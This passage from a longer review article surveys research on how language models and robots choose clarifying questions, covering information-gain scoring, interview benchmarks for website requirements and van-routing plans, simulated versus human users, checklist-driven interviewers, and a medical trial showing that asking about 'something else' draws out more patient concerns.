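In a test with about 40 people in each condition and 15 pairs of New York Times articles, OPEN predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did with any of its own questions. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, its open-ended questions worked far better than either its own comparisons or OPEN's. OPEN gained more from tracking the weights carefully than it lost by restricting the conversation, at least for news articles, where ten features such as "discusses science" account for much of what people prefer.

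Handa and colleagues say the fixed list of features is a limitation and suggest adding features when the system's uncertainty rises. But it may never rise. The coffee robot's uncertainty fell to zero while it was missing the feature that mattered most. It would be better to add features when answers fit none of the hypotheses. Similarly, in ALGAE, GPT-4o proposes a feature after the existing ones fail to explain a demonstration.

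### Five programs that agree

Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, do without a list of features. Their model writes a sample of complete solutions to the user's request and proposes several questions. It then works out how each solution would answer each question, and asks the one whose answers divide the sample best:

score = −Σ pₐ log₂ pₐ,

where pₐ is the share of solutions that give answer a. This is the information-gain formula H(q) − E[H(q | w)] with the second term equal to zero, because each solution gives one definite answer.

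The paper's opening example is a request for a function that searches for an item in a list. The paper shows four programs a model might write, and the table below adds a fifth, which returns −1 when the item is absent. Suppose the user wants to look up names in a guest list that people typed themselves, so "Anna" sometimes appears as "anna".

| Program | What if the item is absent? | What if it appears twice? | Return only true or false? | Ignore capital letters? |
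|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | False | True | Yes | No |
| 2 | None | First position | No | No |
| 3 | Error | First position | No | No |
| 4 | Empty list | Both positions | No | No |
| 5 | −1 | First position | No | No |
| **Score in bits** | **2.32** | **1.37** | **0.72** | **0** |

The model asks what to do when the item is absent but never asks about capital letters, the question this user most needs. The programs all compare text exactly, so they treat "Anna" and "anna" as different names, but none of them mentions capitals, and the method counts that omission as agreement.

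Kobalczyk and colleagues generate candidate questions from the request, separately from the sampled solutions, so the candidates could easily include the right question, "Should the search ignore capital letters?" The scoring step would then reject it because the five sampled programs happened to agree on how to treat capital letters, and a wrong program could satisfy every answer the user gave.

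Questions about specific inputs sometimes avoid this problem by luck. In their coding experiments, Kobalczyk and colleagues have the model ask what a function should return for a given input. Suppose it asks about searching for "anna" in a list containing only "Anna". All five programs treat "anna" as absent, but each reports an absent item differently, so the question scores 2.32 bits. The user answers that the name is in first position, which contradicts all five programs. But if she has already said how to report an absent item, the remaining programs all give the same output and the question scores 0.

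The method works well for ordinary ambiguities. In a game of 20 Questions about animals, shortened to ten rounds, a model using the method sampled 20 animals before each question. It found the right animal more effectively than a model that just wrote a question, or one that wrote five and picked the best by its own judgement. The method also improved code on 48 problems from each of two benchmarks. The advantage shrank with more capable models, which choose better questions unaided. In the coding tests, the answers to the model's questions came from the benchmarks' reference programs, so they did not test what happens when a user wants something the benchmarks' writers did not think of.

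*BED-LLM* (2025) describes a method of showing the model the sampled hypotheses and asking it for questions that split them evenly. This can produce more informative questions, but the questions risk overfitting to the sample. The method worked well when the hypotheses were discrete, and less well when they overlapped in complex ways, as people's preferences often do.

### How common answers crowd out rare ones

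Suppose a model is asked for a search function, and 1% of the programs it writes ignore capitalization. The probability that a sample of n programs contains no such programs is 0.99ⁿ, which is 95% for five programs and 82% for twenty. A sample would need about 300 programs to have a 95% chance of including one.

Even if the sample includes a program that ignores capitals, the model may never ask about them. If one program in twenty ignores capitals, a yes-or-no question about them scores 0.29 bits, compared with 1 bit for a question that splits the sample in half. The model would first ask about features that divide the sample more evenly, and the user might stop answering before it got to capitals.

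Drawing more samples may help less than this arithmetic suggests. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) argues that language models lose diversity at each point in a text where several continuations would be valid, because they give too little probability to some of them. These losses multiply, so a model that kept 90% of the possible diversity at each of 20 choices would end up with about 12%. In one of the paper's examples, the vast majority of answers named Valparaíso in Chile, whether or not the model had seen the user's chat history.

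Even a system that knows how preferences are distributed among its users can have a reason not to ask about them. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) models users who belong to one of two groups with opposite tastes, and who depart from their group's taste on each feature with a fixed probability. The system knows this probability and the size of each group. A user gains one point for each feature the system guesses correctly, and nothing for a feature it guesses wrongly or asks about.

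Suppose there are ten features, 80% of users belong to a majority group, and each user has a 10% chance of departing from her group's taste on any feature. If the system asks nothing and treats everyone as a majority user, it scores 9 for the average majority user and 1 for the average minority user, or 7.40 overall. If it asks about one feature and assumes the user belongs to the group her answer suggests, it averages 7.38 for both groups. A system that maximises the overall average would therefore ask nothing, which raises that average by 0.02 points but lowers the average minority user's score by more than 6. Park and colleagues conclude that asking more can reduce this kind of inequality.

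Their model gives the system more knowledge than any real assistant has, but it fixes the features in advance. Minority users have the opposite preferences from most people on the same ten features. Someone who cares about an eleventh feature belongs to neither the majority nor the minority, and a question about one of the ten would not reveal that preference.

A language model's broad knowledge helps once the user provides some context. If she mentions that guests typed their own names, the model will probably write many more programs that ignore capitals, and the question may then score well. An open question such as "What will you use this for?" could be worth asking before the model draws its sample, even if the model cannot predict which programs the answer would make more likely. The coffee robot could not have used such an answer, because its hypotheses would have stayed the same.

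### Training a model to recover hidden details

The approaches so far rely on prompts or scoring rules, but Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) train the questioner in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*. They start with a complete profile of a film viewer and have a large model, Gemini 2.0, write a question for each part. They then remove the parts one by one, starting with the most specific, until the profile is empty. A smaller model, Gemma, learns to reverse this process by taking a partial profile and writing the question that would recover the next part.

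In tests, the model could ask ten questions to rebuild a profile from nothing, while another language model played the user. Training raised the ROUGE score, which measures how closely the rebuilt text matches the original, from 0.40 to 0.68. As the researchers intended, the trained model began with general subjects such as genre and moved on to details such as directors and visual style.

The questions the model learned to ask depend on what the profiles contain. A language model wrote these profiles from people's film ratings in the MovieLens dataset. One example records a taste for action, adventure, fantasy and comedy, silly humour, epic visuals and films by Steven Spielberg, and limited interest in animated musical dramas. A low rating shows that someone disliked a film, but not that its flashing lights gave her a migraine. The language model writing the profile has to infer a reason,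 and it will usually pick a common one.

The training data is therefore likely to leave out the migraine. No profile mentions flashing lights, so Gemma is trained on no questions about them. If it asked about them during the test, the simulated user would find nothing in the profile, and the system would record "No Preference". The question would use up one of the ten turns, even though a real viewer with migraines would have given the most useful answer of the conversation.

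In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) took very detailed, human-written descriptions of photographs and hid up to 15 details from each. They gave a language model, Qwen3-8B, a request based on the rest of the description and let it question a simulated user who knew the full description. They rewarded the model for the share of hidden details that appeared in its final description of the image.

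When the user was patient and the model could ask one question per hidden detail, it recovered 27.7% of the details before training and 78.2% after. When it could not ask questions, it recovered 14.8% before and 13.6% after, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. Training also helped when the users were people. In a preregistered study, 76 participants tried to reproduce photographs by describing them to the model. With the trained version, they answered an average of 2.81 questions per image instead of 4.90, and the generated images moved closer to the originals.

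Participants could look at the photograph throughout, so they could answer almost any question about it, whereas people who want an image that doesn't exist yet have nothing to check. The reward also depends only on what someone wrote in the description. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a picture of a family at breakfast, where the table matters more than the food if the picture is for a furniture catalogue. But asking "What is the picture for?" would rarely earn a reward in their training, because the descriptions cover what is visible in a photograph and the simulated user's answers must be supported by the description.

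A language model also rated the importance of each detail, and the procedure hid important details more often. The assistant therefore got the most practice recovering details that a language model already considered important. When the assistant could decide when to stop, it tended to stop too early, and recovery fell by 7 to 13 percentage points.

### Attempts to widen the sample

The simplest remedy is to ask the model for variety. Kobalczyk and colleagues told it to produce a "diverse, and representative" set of animals and measured how much information 330 questions would give, on average, about those animals.

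| Animals sampled | Plain prompt | Prompt asking for diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 30 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

Ten animals sampled with the request for diversity were nearly as informative as thirty sampled without it. The request helped much less in larger samples. The 330 questions came from the researchers' own games, so the measure shows whether the animals differed in ways that models already ask about. If every sampled animal were awake by day and no question mentioned sleep, that similarity would not affect the score.

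Kobalczyk and colleagues also found that the questions were significantly worse when they weighted each sampled animal by the probability the model gave it than when they weighted all animals equally. Equal weights stop a common answer from dominating a rare one, but only if the rare one is in the sample.

Varying the prompt can bring in answers that one prompt almost never produces. *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference* (2025) proves that this improves the best of N solutions if the variations really change the output without lowering its quality. Suppose the model writes five search functions for each of four imagined users, one of whom is an event organiser whose guests type their own names. If each program written for her has a 40% chance of ignoring capitalisation, the chance that at least one does is 92%. With twenty programs from the plain prompt, each with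 a 1% chance, it would be 18%.

The hard part is thinking of the organiser. A prompt that asks for "an unusual user" leaves this to the model, which may come up with the same few unusual users each time. OPEN's personas are different settings of the same ten weights, so adding more would not add a feature. Li and colleagues tried using personas, such as a junior surgeon who runs marathons, as substitutes for human participants. Methods that did well with these simulated users generally did well with people too in the reading and email tasks, but not in the moral task. The moral task result is a reason for caution about using personas to predict what unusual people care about.

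Other systems vary the questions instead of the solutions. *CLAIM* (2026) has the model label the aspect that each question addresses and bars later questions from repeating an aspect. This would have stopped Mixtral from asking so often about emergencies. But CLAIM then selects among the questions by how much they should reduce uncertainty, so a question about an unusual feature could still be rejected, as the one about capital letters was.

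Avoiding repetition also did not help every model. When Montazeralghaem and colleagues showed the questioner its previous questions, the trained model did better. The untrained model stopped repeating itself, but its new questions recovered less of the profile. Some of those questions may have been better than this result suggests, because a question about anything outside the profile counted as a failure.

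A catch-all question would avoid the sampling problem, but *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of software tasks, notes that generic questions such as "Can you provide more details?" are easy to answer but give limited guidance. People may find more to say when they have something concrete to react to. The writers in the GATE study saw the gaps in their paragraphs only after reading the test articles, so an interviewer could end by showing the user a few finished results and asking what is wrong with them. For the guest list, this would work only if one of the results were a search for "anna" that fails to find "Anna".

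## Language models as interviewers for software and planning

To count what an interview missed, researchers need to know everything the user wanted. *REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides this for interviews about software, starting from 101 detailed descriptions of websites. Three doctoral students turned each description into a full list of requirements, then wrote a short request that kept the main purpose and dropped the details. A typical request is for a website that can search for stocks and generate reports, with no explanation of how the search works or what a report contains. The dropped details are implicit requirements, which a user needs from a product but leaves out of the request. There were 632, about six per website.

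One language model plays the user. It has the list of implicit requirements and answers questions about them, but volunteers nothing. A second model conducts the interview, asking one question per turn for up to 20 turns, and can stop at any time.

### What seven interviewers found

Jin and colleagues tested seven models, all released between July 2025 and January 2026. Each conducted the interviews twice, once writing its questions directly and once reasoning step by step before each question.

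| Interviewing model | Turns | Requirements found | Turns, reasoning first | Requirements found, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 5.7 | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 5.5 | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 4.5 | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 8.1 | 11% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 4.5 | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 6.9 | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 5.9 | 7% |

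Most of the models stopped long before the 20-turn limit. GPT-5.2 almost always used all 20 turns but found less than one of the six requirements on average, so a longer interview would probably not have helped it much.

Reasoning first did not reliably widen coverage, but it raised every model's score for efficiency. That score gives a question credit if it finds a new requirement, and more credit if it comes early:

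efficiency = Σ hᵢ / log₂(i + 1), divided by the highest sum possible in an interview of that length.

Here hᵢ is 1 if question i found a requirement and 0 if it did not. A model that finds two requirements with its first two questions and then stops scores a perfect 1, even if four other requirements remain. With reasoning, GPT-5.2's efficiency rose from 0.09 to 0.21, but its interviews also shrank from 20 turns to eight, so part of the gain may come from stopping sooner.

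The clearest gap was in visual style, such as layout and colours. DeepSeek V3.2 found 48% of the requirements about what visitors can do on the site and 46% of those about its content, but only 1% of those about style. No other model did better on style. The three kinds are about equally common in the data, so an interviewer that never asks about style misses roughly a third of the requirements.

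### Able to ask, but not asking

All seven models can discuss colour schemes and page layouts at length. Style is therefore an unraised feature and not a missing one.

Changing the instructions can get a model to ask about some of what it misses. In a follow-up paper, *From Chat to Interview*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a short prompt from other researchers that tells the model to behave like a professional interviewer and ask one focused question at a time. Overall coverage rose from 13% to 39%, and coverage of style rose from under 1% to 9%. The baseline figures match the earlier paper's results for GPT-5.2 in every category, so the comparison may mix two closely related models. Even so, the low scores in the first study partly reflect its prompt. The coffee robot is different, because no rewording of its instructions could have given it a way to represent distance to the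 person.

A model may fail to ask a clarifying question because it does not notice that something is unclear, or because it notices and answers anyway. *Knowing but Not Showing* separates these two cases in ten models, now old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5. When asked only whether a question was ambiguous, most of the models recognised 60–80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked to answer the questions, they requested clarification in 5% or less of their answers. They also called many clear questions ambiguous, which inflates the recognition figure, but the gap between 60% and 5% is too wide for this to explain.

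The same study found that models asked clarifying questions even less often when given relevant Wikipedia passages with the user's question. The passages made the question look answerable, though they could not show which meaning the user had in mind. An agent that starts with a folder of company records may ask fewer clarifying questions for the same reason.

Reluctance to ask cannot explain the missing questions about style, however, because Jin and colleagues had told their models to conduct an interview. GPT-5.2 asked about 20 questions per website, nearly all about other subjects. Getting better at spotting ambiguity might not help either, because a request for a stock-search website that does not mention colour contains no unclear wording about colour to spot.

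### Facts that would change the plan

Some omissions are harmless, and a good interviewer would save her questions for the harmful ones. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measure the difference between the two with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks such as routing vans or assigning nurses to shifts. The agent receives a short request and the organisation's records, which are incomplete or out of date. A human or simulated operator knows the facts that the records lack. In one task, the records list 11:40 as vehicle 1's deadline for returning to the depot, but today it must be back by 10:00.

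To score a plan, the benchmark calculates how much worse it is than the best possible plan, as a fraction. A plan that nobody could carry out gets the maximum loss of 1. The value of knowing a fact is then

regret = min over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true).

Suppose the shortest set of routes is 100 kilometres long but gets one van back after 10:00, when it may be due. The shortest set that gets the van back on time is 120 kilometres long. An agent that does not know whether the van has this deadline can choose the short routes, which have a loss of 1 if it does, or the long routes, which have a loss of 0.2 if it doesn't because they are 20% longer than necessary. The long routes have the smaller worst-case loss, so the regret is 0.2.

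A fact that cannot change the plan has zero regret, like the vase that none of the rug robot's useful routes would disturb. The benchmark deliberately includes such facts, called twins, because they sound just as important as the facts that matter. For example, vehicle 2 must be back at the depot by 10:40, but the best plan is the same with or without that deadline.

A fact can also be harmful to overlook even if it doesn't look important in advance. The task with vehicle 1 has an unwritten rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes. The regret for this rule is 0 for an agent that knows only the records, but 0.141 for an agent that also knows every other hidden fact. The regret for the 10:00 deadline falls from 0.353 to 0.007 between the same two cases. An agent that ranked its questions one at a time by their regret would at first see no reason to ask about ride lengths.

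Tang and colleagues tested four recent models with a simulated operator. The table shows what each had learned before it submitted its first plan.

| Model | Questions per task | Learned, of facts that change the best plan | Learned, of twins that do not | First plans that nobody could carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% |
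| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% |

When the models received every hidden fact at the start, only 5–28% of their plans were unworkable, so most of the failures came from missing information rather than an inability to plan. The three models that regularly asked questions learned useful facts only slightly more often than useless ones. With 43 tasks, even that difference is uncertain. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the 95% intervals are 42–63% for useful facts and 30–53% for useless ones.

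On 17 larger tasks, the preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task, more than on the smaller ones, and learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the twins. These tasks have many flights, ships or clients, any of which might have changed since someone last updated the records.

The agents could have put all these facts into words. About half of the hidden facts change a number already in the records, such as a return time. The agent represents the return time but treats the recorded value as settled. About a fifth of the facts make something unavailable, such as a truck that has broken down. Another quarter add a rule that the records do not mention, like the limit on ride lengths. These are more like the style requirements, because nothing the agent sees suggests that the rule exists.

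Tang and colleagues suggest that a solver could rank an agent's candidate questions by regret. This would probably help the agent choose between vehicle 1 and vehicle 2. In the benchmark, however, the researchers wrote the hidden facts. A real agent would have to think of a ride limit before the solver could determine whether the limit mattered.

### How simulated users differ from people

Both benchmarks use language models to play the user, because running thousands of interviews with people would cost too much. To check this substitute, Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions. The participants were not professional dispatchers, so the screen showed them the hidden facts and whether each plan would work.

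When the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of the participants' replies rejected it or hinted at a problem without stating the fact that would have corrected it. A simulated operator with ordinary instructions left out the fact in only 7% of such replies. The participants remembered the facts but wrote briefly, in replies about a third shorter than the simulated ones. An agent developed with simulated users may rely on rejections that include an explanation, and may never learn to ask a person what is wrong with the plan.

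The researchers then built a second simulated operator based on the human sessions. It withholds the fact in 48% of such replies, and the main results above use it. Despite people's brevity, only 7.6% of final plans were unworkable with human operators, compared with 6.1% with the ordinary simulated operator. Even a bare "no" still prompts the agent to look again. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost no questions, yet its average loss fell from 0.98 to 0.62 after rejections. Rejections can correct a plan before it is carried out, but an agent that had already sent out the vans would have learned of its mistake too late.

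The simulated user in the website benchmark could distort the results in both directions. As with the simulated film viewer, a question about anything not on its list counts as wasted, even one that a real client might welcome, such as whether blind customers will use the site. But the simulated user also has a ready answer about every colour and layout on its list, whereas a real client may not know what they like until they see it.

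Jin and colleagues compared their simulated user with people in 33 real interviews about a salon and a ski resort. They replayed each interviewer's questions and checked whether the simulated user revealed a requirement when the real person had. Agreement was substantial, with a kappa of 0.73, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. But the simulated user also received a label marking each question as relevant or not, which made agreement easier. Because the questions were fixed, the test could not show whether a real client would have steered the conversation to a new topic.

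People's wishes also change during a task. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes a study of people using an agent that operates a computer. Five participants added menu items to their request after seeing what was available, and others wanted a different format once they saw the output. No question asked before the agent began could have uncovered a wish for a dish the user did not know was available, but the agent could have shown her the menu and then asked. Neither benchmark rewards an interviewer for showing users the options before asking, because a simulated user with a fixed list has nothing to discover.

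### Follow-up questions that avoid known mistakes

Teachers of interviewing have long listed common mistakes, and a language model can use those lists. In *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025) collected 14 such mistakes from earlier research. Some are failures to pursue something, such as an unstated assumption or an alternative. Others are problems of wording, such as using jargon or asking a question that is too long. The researchers gave GPT-4o one mistake to avoid and a remark from a real interview, for example about how someone looks for an apartment, and GPT-4o wrote a follow-up question.

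A human analyst wrote questions for the same remarks. In 87 of 128 pairs, raters who did not know the source of each question judged GPT-4o's to be better at avoiding the mistake. They also found its questions more relevant, clearer and more likely to draw out an informative reply. But nobody answered the questions, so the study measured how good raters judged the questions to be, not how many new needs they would have revealed.

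GPT-4o had more trouble when it had to avoid all 14 mistakes at once. By its own assessment, only one of its 30 questions did so. All 30 avoided jargon, but only eight considered alternatives. The analyst judged that none of the 30 questions human interviewers had originally asked looked for alternatives. Failing to look for alternatives is one of the most important of the 14 mistakes for unraised features, because an interviewer who makes it stays on subjects that have already come up.

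On Jin and colleagues' website benchmark, mistake-guided prompting found 52% of the implicit requirements, the best result of any method without a checklist, but only 17% of those about style. The method bases each question on what the user has just said, which may explain the difference. If a client talks only about search filters, even an excellent follow-up question will uncover more about filters rather than style.

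### A checklist from other projects

Experienced analysts also work from a mental checklist. They know that a website needs decisions about searching, accounts and appearance, whether or not the client mentions them. Jin and colleagues built an interviewer called OntoAgent that stores such a checklist as an ontology, in this case a tree with three levels. Human experts supplied the top level, which consists of interaction, content and style. The second level contains broad topics such as search, and the third contains specific details such as sorting rules, each with a suggested question.

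A language model fills in the lower two levels from descriptions of other websites, five for each type of site. Before the interview, OntoAgent ranks the branches by relevance to the client's request. It asks about the most promising detail, then reorders the remaining details after each answer. If the client says she doesn't need visitors to log in, OntoAgent drops all questions about logging in.

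The table shows how much of each kind of requirement the different methods found with GPT-5.1.

| Method | All requirements | Interaction | Content | Style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic instructions | 13% | 19% | 13% | under 1% |
| Short interviewer prompt | 39% | 59% | 51% | 9% |
| Mistake-guided questions | 52% | 70% | 65% | 17% |
| OntoAgent | 69% | 74% | 64% | 55% |

OntoAgent's lead over mistake-guided questions comes almost entirely from style. The checklist also mattered more than the choice of model. Claude Opus 4.5 found 8% of the requirements unaided and 63% with OntoAgent. DeepSeek V3.2, the best interviewer without help, rose from 32% to 55%, the lowest score with OntoAgent among the six alternative models.

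These results confirm that the models could have asked about style. They are weaker evidence that OntoAgent can find requirements nobody anticipated. The experts' three headings are the same three that the benchmark uses to sort its hidden requirements, so OntoAgent started with the categories it would be tested on. The descriptions behind the lower levels do not overlap with the test websites, but they come from the same collection, so OntoAgent learns from them what that collection's writers tend to specify. If none of the descriptions mentioned screen readers, OntoAgent would probably have no question about blind customers.

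Merker and colleagues' robots had a similar limit, since they could ask only about features on a given list. A language model's list is much easier to extend, however. A robot's designer needs a sensor or a calculation to add a feature such as distance to a person. OntoAgent's designer can add accessibility just by typing the word, and the model can supply sensible questions about it, but she still has to think of the heading. If a model wrote its own headings, it might produce mostly common ones, as happened when a model sampled search functions that were all case-sensitive.

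A longer checklist also has drawbacks. When the language model read 15 descriptions per type of site instead of five, coverage rose from 69% to 73%. With 20, the questions became less efficient, probably because OntoAgent had more branches to choose from at the start. The simulated client always answers up to 20 questions, but real clients would lose patience sooner.

Jin and colleagues also had six students play the owner of a salon or the manager of a ski resort. The students rated OntoAgent's effectiveness at 5.87 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.11 for mistake-guided questions. But the ratings were subjective, and the students were playing written roles, so the study does not show whether OntoAgent would uncover the students' own needs.

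### Inferring needs that nobody stated

A system can also propose a need and let people judge it. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (Sivakumar, Lochner and colleagues, 2026) describes LENS, which reads the transcript of a finished interview. The study used 12 hour-long interviews at a cybersecurity company. One speaker wanted information about analysts' performance gathered in one place. LENS connected this with the hours that team leads spent listening to recorded calls and with a list of the company's software. It then proposed using an existing chatbot to transcribe and screen the calls, although the speaker had not requested this.

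LENS, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced 104 such proposals. Two of the company's experts reviewed them and judged, on average, that 75% would save time. They also often found the proposals new. The experts agreed with each other only moderately, with a kappa of 0.54. About half of their comments complained of too little technical detail, and about a sixth said that the software could not do what LENS proposed.

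The experts only had to recognise a good idea, as the business students did when they ticked objectives on a checklist. Unlike the checklist, LENS tailored its suggestions to what people had said about their work, so a company could use it between two interviews to prepare questions for the second.

The study could not measure how many unstated needs LENS missed, because nobody had a complete list of them. LENS's template also favours one kind of need, since every proposal must explain how "automating" some activity would solve a problem. In the same interview, the speaker suggested searching the company's internal messages for recurring questions to find where analysts need help. An analyst might not want her employer to assess her on her requests for help, but a wish to leave something unautomated does not fit the template. Sivakumar and colleagues recognise part of this problem and want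 future versions to consider whether a proposal is ethical and acceptable to the people it affects.

### Asking people whether there is something else

The simplest remedy is for the interviewer to ask whether anything else matters, which requires no checklist or transcript. A system cannot calculate the value of this question, for the same reasons the kitchen robot's "something else" hypothesis failed, but it can still ask it. Doctors face the same problem. According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, patients bring an average of three concerns to a primary care visit, and a typical opening question often draws out just one.

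*Reducing patients' unmet concerns in primary care* (2007) reports a trial of two catch-all questions, led by the sociologist John Heritage. It involved 20 family doctors in Los Angeles County and a town in Pennsylvania. According to UCLA Health's *'Some' difference in bedside manner reduces patients' unmet needs*, the study followed 224 patients. Before the visit, the patients listed the concerns they planned to raise. Once a patient had explained the first one, half the doctors asked, "Is there anything else you want to address in the visit today?" The other half asked the same question with "something else" in place of "anything else". The doctors were randomly assigned to a wording, according to InSight+'s *Managing multiple patient concerns in a GP consultation*.

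Among patients who had listed more than one concern, 90% said yes when the doctor's question used the word "something" and 53% when it used "anything", according to *Changing one word in a question from the doctor*, a summary from the US health agency that funded the trial. The "something" question eliminated more than three-quarters of unmet concerns. The "anything" question did no better than the control, and neither question made visits longer.

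Summers, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Soliciting additional concerns in the primary care consultation*, give the linguistic explanation behind the trial, which is that "any" tends to invite a no and "some" tends to invite a yes. They interviewed 18 British doctors who had taken part in a similar study. Most found the questions easy to use, but they disagreed about whether to ask every patient. Some worried about uncovering trivial complaints in a ten-minute appointment, while others preferred to hear about a breast lump at the start rather than as the patient was leaving.

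A catch-all question can therefore work very well, but the trial tested it under favourable conditions. The patients had listed their concerns shortly before the visit, and the researchers counted a concern as unmet if it was on the list and the visit did not address it. These patients needed a chance to raise concerns they already had in mind, whereas the business students needed reminding of objectives they could not recall.

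Specific questions can help people who know about a concern but hesitate to bring it up. *The person-based development and realist evaluation of a pre-consultation form* describes a form that patients filled in before seeing a doctor. Because it asked about particular problems, some patients raised worries they might otherwise have kept to themselves. One woman with lupus feared that a pain in her side came from her liver, but did not want to seem to be telling the doctor how to do his job. A client may be just as reluctant to tell a professional designer that she dislikes his colours.

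Neither interview benchmark tests a catch-all question properly. In Ask2Decide, the operator refuses to answer "any other constraints?" because the researchers expected the question to reveal every hidden fact at once. A simulated operator might well answer that way, but the human participants revealed an average of 1.4 facts per reply, under rules that allowed only specific questions. The patients who were asked "anything else" often said no despite having more to discuss.

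OntoAgent uses a limited catch-all question. After several fruitless questions under one heading, it asks, "Are there any other requirements related to interaction?" If the client says no, it deletes every remaining question under that heading. The simulated client can consult her full list of requirements, so her "no" is fairly reliable. A real client would answer from memory, and the "any" wording made no measurable difference in the doctors' offices. OntoAgent could instead ask whether there is "something else" and keep its most important questions even after a "no".
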